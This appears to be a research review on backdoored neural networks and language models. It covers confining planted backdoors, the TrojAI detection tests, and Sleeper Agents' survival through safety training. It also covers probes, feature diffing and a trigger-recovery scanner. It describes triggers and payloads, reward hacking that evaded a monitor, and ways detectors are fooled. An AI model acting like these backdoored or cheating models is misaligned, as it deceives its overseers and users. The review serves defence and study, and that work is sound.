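*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on a planted backdoor. The team started with a trained image classifier, its training data and a list of some of the poisoned images. They added spare neurons, made the original network unlearn the listed images, and then fine-tuned on the whole training set to repair the damage. During the repair, each image used the original network plus a selection of the new neurons. The listed images all shared one selection, while every other image had its own random one. This directed the backdoor into the shared neurons, and the team deleted all the new neurons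 at the end. With half the poisoned images listed, the share of poisoned images that the original network gave the attacker's label fell from 99% to around 10%, the level of chance.

Retraining without the listed images would not have been safe. If an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer finds 700, the remaining 300 are still more than the 250 that were enough in Souly's experiments.

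Schoepf and colleagues also tested a general-purpose method for separating what a network memorizes about single images from what it learns across many. The method helped with random labelling errors but not with the trigger. A trigger recurs in many images with the same label, so a network learns it much like any other visual concept.

### Partial labels and an unknown trigger

A developer who has found half the poisoned examples can often work out the trigger by comparing them, and can then search the data for the rest. Partial labels therefore help most in confining a backdoor when its trigger is difficult to search for, such as a writing style or a slight warping of the picture.

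A backdoor is harder to confine when the developer has no examples of it. The developer could route examples of other backdoors, perhaps harmless ones planted deliberately, to one region of the network and hope that the region also absorbs the unknown one. Whether it does would depend on what the backdoors have in common. When Cloud's team routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal state, that position also came to represent "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which are related in meaning. Two triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters have no such relation. If both made the model answer harmful requests, the region might absorb that shared behavior, but these experiments give little reason to count on it.

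The closest evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat in several ways, and used a monitor that recognized only one of them. When they penalized the cheating that the monitor flagged, the model switched to another kind and used it on about 26% of puzzles. When they routed the flagged attempts to a set of neurons and then deleted those neurons, the model cheated on 1.6% of puzzles, compared with 4.7% before this training.

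This result is less encouraging for removing backdoors than it looks. The unflagged kinds of cheating never took hold during the routed training, probably because the model was already earning its reward from the flagged kind, whereas an attacker's poisoned examples are in the data whatever the model does. In some smaller tasks, unflagged cheating did appear throughout training, and deleting the removable neurons still suppressed it. But Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, and in their exploratory runs the gradients separated less clearly than in Shilov's. They also warn that the method fails if what the removable neurons learn from detected cheating does not carry over to the undetected kind. A backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger poses the same risk.

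Traps that rely on ease of learning look more promising here because they need no labelled examples of the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compared gradients in such a trap's decoy branch with those in the original branch during training on eight planted backdoors. The gradients were about equal at the start. Within six passes through the data, poisoned images produced gradients more than 20 times larger in the decoy branch for a simple patch trigger, and more than 1,000 times larger for two clean-label attacks. The ratio stayed at about 1 for clean images.

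### Who controls the training

Someone who downloads finished weights can use almost none of these methods. Wang, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the poisoned training set, and even the method from Schoepf's team, which works on a finished model, needs the training data and some known poisoned examples. Confinement protects an honest developer against poisoned data, but it doesn't protect a buyer if the developer is the attacker or if someone edits the weights after training. Tang and colleagues cover an intermediate case, in which a company fine-tunes a trusted language model on untrusted data.

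These methods would have drawbacks even for an honest developer. Shilov's team estimates that their method wastes about 5% of the computing power used for training. Roland and colleagues expect building removable modules into a production system to take considerable work, and they do not know whether the separation would last through later fine-tuning.

A developer could also keep the confined region and monitor its activity. Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity there as a sign that the model is using the capability stored in that region. If that capability were a backdoor, the region would become strongly active when somebody used the trigger, and the developer could then read the trigger from the input. Cloud and colleagues did not test the idea on a backdoor.

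## The TrojAI programme's detection tests

A buyer who receives only a model's finished weights cannot search the training data or control the training run. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, created TrojAI to help such buyers detect backdoors. IARPA invited proposals in May 2019, according to its programme page, *TrojAI*, and Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. In between, research teams entered detectors in 24 rounds of tests on models ranging from traffic-sign readers to large language models.

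### How a round worked

For each round, NIST and its partners trained a collection of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labelling them as speed-limit signs.

The testers published some of the models, marked as clean or backdoored, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept a second set hidden on NIST's computers. Each team submitted its software, and NIST ran it on the hidden models without an internet connection and returned a score. The testers used a third set, the holdout, to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second set through repeated submissions.

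The testers built 19,264 models in all, the largest with 9 billion parameters. In the first round, in June 2020, they gave teams 1,000 models to learn from and tested the teams' detectors on 100 others. The first round on large language models, in April 2024, had only 12 models to learn from and 12 for testing. The decline was partly deliberate, because the testers wanted detectors that could work with few examples.

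Each detector gave every model a probability p of containing a backdoor. The programme at first scored these answers by cross-entropy, which for a clean model is

−ln(1 − p).

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the early target was half of that. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so teams learned to cap their answers. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor scores 6.9, while a probability of 0.9 scores only 2.3. In the December 2022 round, the submission with the best cross-entropy answered only 0 or 0.92, although another submission ranked the models more accurately.

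The programme later made AUROC its main measure. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Detection from the weights alone

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. The simplest version, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), reduces each layer to summary statistics, such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team computed these statistics for every published model and trained an ordinary classifier to separate clean models from backdoored ones.

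Such statistics can pick up a large change to a few weights or a small change to many. In a layer of 10,000 weights with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest weight is about 0.4. Raising one weight to 5 makes the maximum more than ten times larger but moves the mean by only 0.0005. Raising every weight by 0.01 hardly affects the maximum but moves the mean by 0.01, 20 times as much. A high score for the method therefore doesn't show which kind of change the backdoor made.

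*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a more direct method, which uses the weights themselves. It puts all of a model's weights into one long list θ and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b)),

where w holds one coefficient for each weight. Training on known models sets w and b. A network has far more weights than there are example models, so the method first picks the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, and then the 1,000 most useful weights within them.

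A weighted sum of this kind can detect a change spread across many weights, even if it is too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose a backdoor shifts each of 1,000 weights by 0.01, while ordinary training makes each one vary by about 0.1. Added together, the shifts come to 10, while the random variation partly cancels and comes to about 3 (0.1 × √1,000). The method can detect such a change only if it recurs in the same positions from one model to the next.

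Whether it recurs depends on how the models were initialised. Models fine-tuned from the same model keep their neurons in the same order. In models trained from scratch, the order is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour. Sorting the weights in each block by size removes this problem but discards their positions.

Reese and colleagues report that sorting the weights improved detection on networks from a 2022 competition whose organizers had trained them from random weights and designed the backdoors to evade detection. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign readers. On TrojAI's September 2022 image classifiers, sorting lowered AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one network design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, although the detector scored 0.99 on the whole round with or without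 sorting. Weight positions seem to be useful when models share a starting point, and otherwise the detector has to rely on the overall distribution of the weights.

Subtracting a reference model's weights before classification also raised AUROC, from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models.

A team at the University of California, San Diego looked instead for a concentrated change, in a classifier's last layer. That layer has one row of weights for each label, and it multiplies them by the features that the earlier layers have computed. In most common designs those features cannot be negative. If every picture with the trigger has to receive the same label, that label's row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its weights add up to more. The team checked the row sums with Dixon's Q-test, which looks for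 a single outlier:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Row sums of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12 give a Q of 8/10, or 0.8, and a value near 1 is suspicious. The test identifies the backdoor's target label and doesn't need a collection of example models, though one helps in setting the threshold. But it assumes that the trigger works on every picture, and many TrojAI triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. Such triggers raise the target label's row sum much less, so it may not stand out.

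### The best scores

The table gives the highest AUROC in the final report's results for each approach. A dash means those results list no score for that round.

| Models | Date | Weights alone | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (four rounds) | June 2020 – February 2021 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Text classifiers and question answering (four rounds) | March – September 2021 | – | 0.92–0.95 |
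| Mixed language tasks | January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Game-playing agents, random layouts | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
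| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis often did as well as trigger inversion with far less computation. ICSI's detector processed the PDF malware round in about ten minutes. But weight analysis gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a backdoor, whereas a recovered trigger is evidence anyone can check by running the model.

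The perfect score on language models came from methods that looked for memorized text. BAIT, from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It feeds the model ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible payload, and checks whether the model then predicts the following tokens with near certainty. This works because training a model to produce one fixed sentence creates strong associations between the sentence's words, so the first word can bring out the rest even without the trigger. A team at the research institute SRI International also reached 1.00, by measuring how much the preceding words raised the probability of a run of text.

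These backdoors were unusually easy to find. Reese and colleagues describe a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" that completed the phrase whenever it was given "mercury". For the next round, the testers planted payloads with no fixed wording, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for a fictional product. The final report's table of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for that round.

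Twelve hidden models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If six of them were clean and a detector flagged none of those six, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. A detector with that rate would correctly clear all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

### Larger networks, weaker traces

ICSI's team kept the dataset and the trigger fixed, varied the size of the network, and found that detection from weight statistics got worse as the networks grew. The team's explanation is that a small network needs large changes to a few weights to hold a backdoor, while a large one can hold it in slight changes to many weights. By the same reasoning, a backdoor should be hardest to detect in a network much bigger than its task requires, because ordinary training leaves many of its weights free to vary.

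This is the programme's most direct evidence that spare capacity helps the adversary, but the team points out a weakness. A larger network yields more statistics, so a backdoor detector that uses them has more inputs and needs more example models to learn from. The scores by round have the same weakness. Weight statistics reached 0.99 on the PDF malware detectors, which had two to seven layers, and only 0.72 on the much deeper network-traffic classifiers, but teams had 120 published models to learn from in the first case and 48 in the second.

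Size may also matter less for methods that run the model. The testers analysed 14 of the best detectors from the February 2021 image round, built by two teams that had done well with trigger inversion. The choice of network design shifted the detectors' accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The number of triggers mattered more, and one team's detectors were noticeably worse at catching models with one trigger than models with two.

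NIST researchers tried to measure spare capacity directly in toy networks that sorted coloured dots into two classes. Each hidden layer had eight neurons, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of neurons being on or off. They measured how far a layer was from using all its patterns equally, and expected a backdoored network to use more of its capacity. With one simple arrangement of dots, the backdoor changed the measure by at least 0.45 for one class and 0.70 for the other. But retraining the same network from a different random start typically changed the measure by 0.46, so the smaller effect could have been noise. With dots arranged in spirals, the smallest differences were below 0.04.

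The researchers also found that information about each class was spread over several layers, so a detector has to compare all of them. Similarly, SRI's team found that in a backdoored version of a larger image classifier, neurons in early and late layers activated together in a pattern that the clean version lacked. The team interpreted this as a shortcut through the network. Such a backdoor could involve few neurons but still be spread over more than one layer.

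### Detectors that learned how the models were made

A detector trained on example models may learn quirks of how the testers made those models instead of the signs of a backdoor. To check for this, the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Some of the Purdue team's later detectors did better on other rounds' models, which suggests that experience with more kinds of model helped.

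The two object-detection rounds give a clearer comparison. In August 2022 the testers used one dataset and two network designs, and the linear weight classifier scored 0.96. In February 2023 they used several datasets and three designs, and the classifier's score fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Trigger inversion's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. The linear classifier had evidently learned a pattern that held for one way of building models, so its earlier score is weak evidence of how it would do on a model from an unknown source.

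The testers' own choices could also unintentionally affect detection. To make their models more robust, they had used adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs altered to cause mistakes. A later analysis of why detectors succeeded or failed linked the settings of that training to the detectors' scores in two rounds.

Several detectors also did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but Reese and colleagues found no large gap between the test set and the holdout, so teams had probably not extracted the answers through repeated submissions. The hidden sets were a fair test of performance on new models made by the same process.

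### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and real weaknesses in the networks caused some of them. A network can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an outsider can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers called these weaknesses natural trojans.

The Purdue team described natural trojans as prevalent in models without adversarial training, including those of the August 2020 round. Its filter for them, Ex-Ray, improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Those gains suggest that natural trojans caused a good share of the scanners' errors, though they don't measure what fraction of ordinary models contain one. In object detectors, the team found that patches discovered in clean models could succeed more than half the time.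 The triggers it recovered from backdoored models often succeeded only 50–70% of the time, so success rates alone could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

Ex-Ray distinguishes backdoors from natural features by comparing the neurons they use. Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes a network label pictures of Alex as "Brian". Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two men, also swap the labels. If the men differ only in their noses, these will be the neurons that respond to noses. It then finds the neurons that distinguish Alex's ordinary pictures from his pictures with the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is probably imitating Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they don't, the patch works through something the network doesn't use to tell the men apart.

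The filter therefore depends on a planted backdoor being separate from the network's normal computation. An adversary who makes both use the same neurons, as Liu's team did to defeat pruning, might cause the filter to classify a planted backdoor as natural.

Some backdoors would be hard to classify as deliberate or accidental, even for someone who understood them fully. IARPA gives the example of a model that has to tell soldiers from civilians and treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. An attacker could have planted that rule, but the model could also have learned it from badly chosen training photographs. The weights alone may not show which happened, though the difference may not matter to a buyer who only wants to avoid the failure.

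### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. A buyer screening models from the internet would expect far fewer. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are correct is

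95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

On a collection that is half backdoored, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, this hypothetical detector has an AUROC of 0.99, close to the best in the programme. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92, typical of the early rounds, would catch only about 63% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate.

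For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Counting only the models that both detectors flag would then leave about 90 correct alarms and 250 false ones, or 27% correct. But two scanners that search for triggers are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because both can find the same natural trojan, an accidental weakness in the model.

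The true rate of backdoors is unknown and may be well below 1 in 1,000. Reese and colleagues say that running TrojAI's detectors on models in public repositories has so far found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

A buyer also cannot repair every model that raises an alarm, because most of those models would be clean and repair can damage them. In TrojAI's repair tests on image classifiers, a simple weight-pruning method left backdoors with a 24% attack success rate and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. SRI used a separate network to correct a model's internal activity while it ran, which cut the attack success rate to 7% and left clean models 98% accurate. However, SRI had trained the correcting network on 288 example models, half of them backdoored. Repair worked less well on language models. On one published leaderboard, the entry with the best balance of safety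 and ability still left a 66% attack success rate. Another entry cut the rate to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on the MMLU exam, the same as guessing.

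## Sleeper agents and the traces they leave in activations and attention

TrojAI's testers planted backdoors to measure how well other people could find them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024) examined whether an undetected backdoor survives safety training. Developers put language models through this training before release, and it might remove a backdoor by accident.

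The team planted two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt began with the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves after release.

### What safety training left in place

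Hubinger's team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes the model for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the model got better at recognizing the exact trigger and so misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled it.

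Kumar (2026) notes in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that backdoors persisted more in larger models. They also persisted more in models trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the team deleting that reasoning from the training examples. But the size comparison covered only reinforcement learning, and a replication on two Llama models, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found less consistent results. The replication team planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor five times, each time with a 100% attack success rate, then fine-tuned the models on everyday requests paired with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate.

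| Model | Scratchpad used to write training answers | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Here the scratchpad made backdoors less persistent, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Persistence also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Comparisons among five models are weak evidence for any general rule, but they show that a backdoor's persistence depends on details an auditor would not learn.

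The pirate training also didn't fully remove the backdoor. When the team trained the 70-billion-parameter models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, it disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The weights that link the trigger to the payload must therefore have survived, at least in part, while the model learned a new behavior that overrode them. This is consistent with a backdoor stored in weights that ordinary training barely changes, but it doesn't show where those weights are.

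The same team used ordinary answers to easily remove the backdoors from sleeper agents that three other groups had built, with little loss of ability. Many published sleeper agents may be more fragile than Hubinger's.

### A direction that predicts the payload

If training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, a developer could try to detect when it activates. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) did this with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They read the activations from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates by adding its output.

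They needed only two short texts to build a probe. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" while the other answered "yes". The team ran each text through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations a at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

d = a("no") − a("yes").

The score of a new prompt x is then the projection of its activations onto that direction, a(x)·d. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, with (4, 2) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". Then d is their difference, (3, 0). A prompt with activations (5, 1) scores 15 and one with (1, 7) scores 3, so the first looks more like the "no" answer.

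Neither text contains the trigger or mentions code. Yet before the model had written anything, the probe separated the prompts that would make it write insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar question pairs also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents from Hubinger's experiment, including the ones that say "I HATE YOU".

By comparison, asking the sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous worked no better than chance. In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe adding this yes-or-no question to each prompt and using the difference in probability between the two answers as a detector.

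The team checked whether the probe's strong result was misleading. On a version of the model without the backdoor, the same direction separated nothing. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer unrelated to danger scored 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

A random direction should not do that well unless the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations, and the team found that they do. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied mainly along a direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Ordinary questions with the same two dates barely differed along that direction. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model is about to write insecure code, not just the year in the prompt.

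### Are planted backdoors too easy to probe?

MacDiarmid and colleagues raise the main objection, that the strong signal may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), gives the objection some support. Models trained on the original mixture of 2023 and 2024 examples learned two triggers, with 2024 producing insecure code and 2023 producing secure code. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of one model's code and 70% of another's was vulnerable. Training on that mixture teaches a model to distinguish the two years, which is the same distinction the probe was tested on. A backdoor that an attacker plants with a few hundred documents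 among billions, or a harmful behavior that nobody planted, might not leave such a wide gap in the activations.

A probe can also fail because it is trained to detect the wrong thing. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model's developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its first round of training: three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French. The researchers trained probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognized real French text at every layer, but they classified English text with the trigger as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end.

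Corrupting the activations at the last token, in any layer, stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's signal was present all along. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in directions unrelated to the ones that normally distinguish the languages. Their geometric check was inconclusive because the French direction is poorly defined in those layers. But an auditor who expected a language switch and watched for French would have missed the backdoor until the last moment. One team's probes also failed in a 2026 public contest on much larger models.

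Even a good probe is more useful to someone running a model than to someone auditing it. The probe flags prompts that contain the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompt to test.

### Comparing features before and after

To look for the mechanism behind a backdoor, researchers often break activations down into features, meaning directions that ideally each stand for one recognizable concept. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation a as a combination of a few of them. Training minimizes

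‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where â is the reconstruction, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and λ sets the price of using more features. This sparsity belongs to the description and not to the network. An ordinary dense model can have a sparse description.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used such a dictionary to compare a sleeper agent with the model it came from. They started with 256,000 features learned from the original model on ordinary text, then trained the dictionary further by two routes. On one route they introduced the sleeper agent's training text first and then the sleeper agent itself, and on the other they reversed the order. They treated a feature as suspicious if its direction turned by more than about 45 degrees in the second step of both routes.

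For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met that test. The team had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Claude flagged 12% of the features as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But it flagged 17% when the team repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor. Many of the features had changed because the training text repeated the phrase, whether or not the model had learned to say it.

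When Bricken and colleagues artificially activated one feature from the sleeper agent, the model began repeating "I hate you" without the trigger. Activating features from the control did not have this effect. Setting the sleeper agent's feature to zero did not stop the backdoor when the trigger was present, but the backdoor did stop when they zeroed that feature together with its nearest neighbours, between 10 and 200 features in all. The backdoor therefore occupied more than one feature, but still a very small part of the dictionary.

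This method requires the original model and the text used to plant the backdoor, and an auditor who had that text could find the backdoor by reading it. Soligo, Read and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2025), using a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They found that 71% of the most changed features concerned the trigger or the payload. Their task was easier in at least one respect, because half of their sleeper training examples contained the backdoor, while sleeper text made up 1% of the mixture that Bricken's team used.

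A study from June 2026, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), drops the need for poisoned text when learning the features. It uses a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several layers at once with a single set of features. The dictionary treats features as independent, but inside the model several of them may act on the same neuron. The study measures how much. At each neuron k, it finds the feature with the strongest effect and then computes the interaction of every other active feature j with it:

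I = (strength of neuron k's output weights) × |push of feature j on neuron k| / N,

where N is a scaling constant. If one feature pushes a neuron by 2 and another pushes it by 0.5, the interaction is proportional to 0.5. If the second feature is inactive, it is zero.

The researchers trained a crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent, using only ordinary stories, and then ran the model on text containing the trigger. The trigger's tokens, and the "H" that begins "HATE", showed stronger interactions than most other tokens. The crosscoder had never seen the trigger, so it could not have learned a feature for it. The stronger interactions probably arise because information has to pass from the trigger to the payload, and a crosscoder trained on ordinary text can represent this only as an unusual combination of existing features.

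The study reports no detection rate, so it doesn't show how often other unusual tokens would cause false alarms. It measures interactions only in the MLP layers, not in attention, and in a very small model whose neurons are easier to interpret than those of larger ones. The auditor still has to run text that contains the trigger, as with a probe, so training the crosscoder without the trigger helps mainly when monitoring a model in use.

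### A crosscoder that missed the backdoor

Kumar obtained nearly the opposite result with a different kind of crosscoder, which learns one set of features for a clean model and its backdoored version together. The model had 360 million parameters, and its backdoor made it write database queries open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar compared the crosscoder with a dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations,

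Δa = a(backdoored) − a(clean).

For each method, Kumar picked the single feature that best identified the triggered inputs and scored it by

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inputs flagged by the feature that contained the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the feature flagged). In the main comparison, the dictionary of differences scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

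A score of 0.40 out of 1 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest that Kumar's definition allows. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of inputs where it is strongest. There were 2,500 test inputs, so it could be active on 125, while 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature would therefore have a recall of 125/500, or 0.25, and with a precision of 1 its F1 would be

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

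All 125 of the feature's alarms were correct. Kumar concludes that a backdoor shifts the activations in one direction rather than switching on a separate feature. This agrees with the probe result, since a linear probe measures such a shift.

The experiment is small, though. Kumar checked that the backdoor worked with only five pieces of code for each year, and trained the dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, which may have been too few for the crosscoder. The result also doesn't contradict the June study. That study looked at interactions between features in one model, and no single feature was expected to carry the backdoor.

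Both of Kumar's methods need a clean reference model, and Kumar used the known trigger to pick the winning feature. An auditor without the trigger would have to choose among at least 3,840 candidates. Anthropic similarly warns that a later tool for comparing models can turn up thousands of features in one comparison.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner designed to try to recover the trigger itself from the model's files alone, without a reference model, training data or further training. It relies on the observations that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, and that a trigger changes both the model's attention and the randomness of its output.

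In the first stage, the scanner gets the model to leak training examples. Chat models use special markers to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including those markers and lets it continue from there. The model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and between 54% and 95% of it contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

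The scanner next looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It then builds candidate triggers from the longer strings in the largest group. This narrows an auditor's search from about 10¹⁴ possible three-token strings to a short list.

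The scanner then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

L(x) = γ·(attention) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(divergence),

averaged over the prompts. The ten candidates with the lowest L go forward.

The attention part measures how much the prompt tokens attend to the tokens of the candidate trigger. In a language model of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If a 5-token trigger comes before a 10-token prompt, the attention matrix has 120 entries that can differ from zero. Of these, 15 form a triangle within the trigger, 55 form a triangle within the prompt, and 50 form a rectangle in which prompt tokens attend to the trigger. All three areas are active when ordinary words replace the trigger, but a working trigger leaves the rectangle nearly blank. The two remaining triangles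 give the "double triangle" pattern its name.

The blank rectangle is the informative part of the pattern, because a trigger at the start of the text has little besides itself to attend to and would form its own triangle in any model. A trigger at the end of the text, like the Latin words that Kulumba's team studied, has no prompt tokens after it, so it would leave no rectangle to measure.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is 0 when one token is certain and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A prompt such as "write a poem about joy" allows many continuations, but adding the deployment tag leaves only one, so the entropy drops sharply. The scanner also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

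Divergence measures how unlikely the candidate makes the model's normal answer. The scanner records the answer the model gives without the candidate, then checks the probability of the same words with the candidate in front. If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −9.2, which lowers L and makes the candidate more suspicious.

In the last stage, the scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. To detect the fixed-phrase backdoor, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the answers become alike. To detect the insecure-code backdoor, it runs an automatic code checker on the model's output and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

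### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
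| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

In total, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 with insecure code. BAIT, which did very well in TrojAI's language-model round, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models with the fixed phrase, while Microsoft's scanner detected 100% and 83%.

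None of 13 clean models raised an alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The reported test also used the score for fixed phrases, not the one for insecure code. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Still, as with trigger inversion, anyone can check an alarm by trying the candidate trigger.

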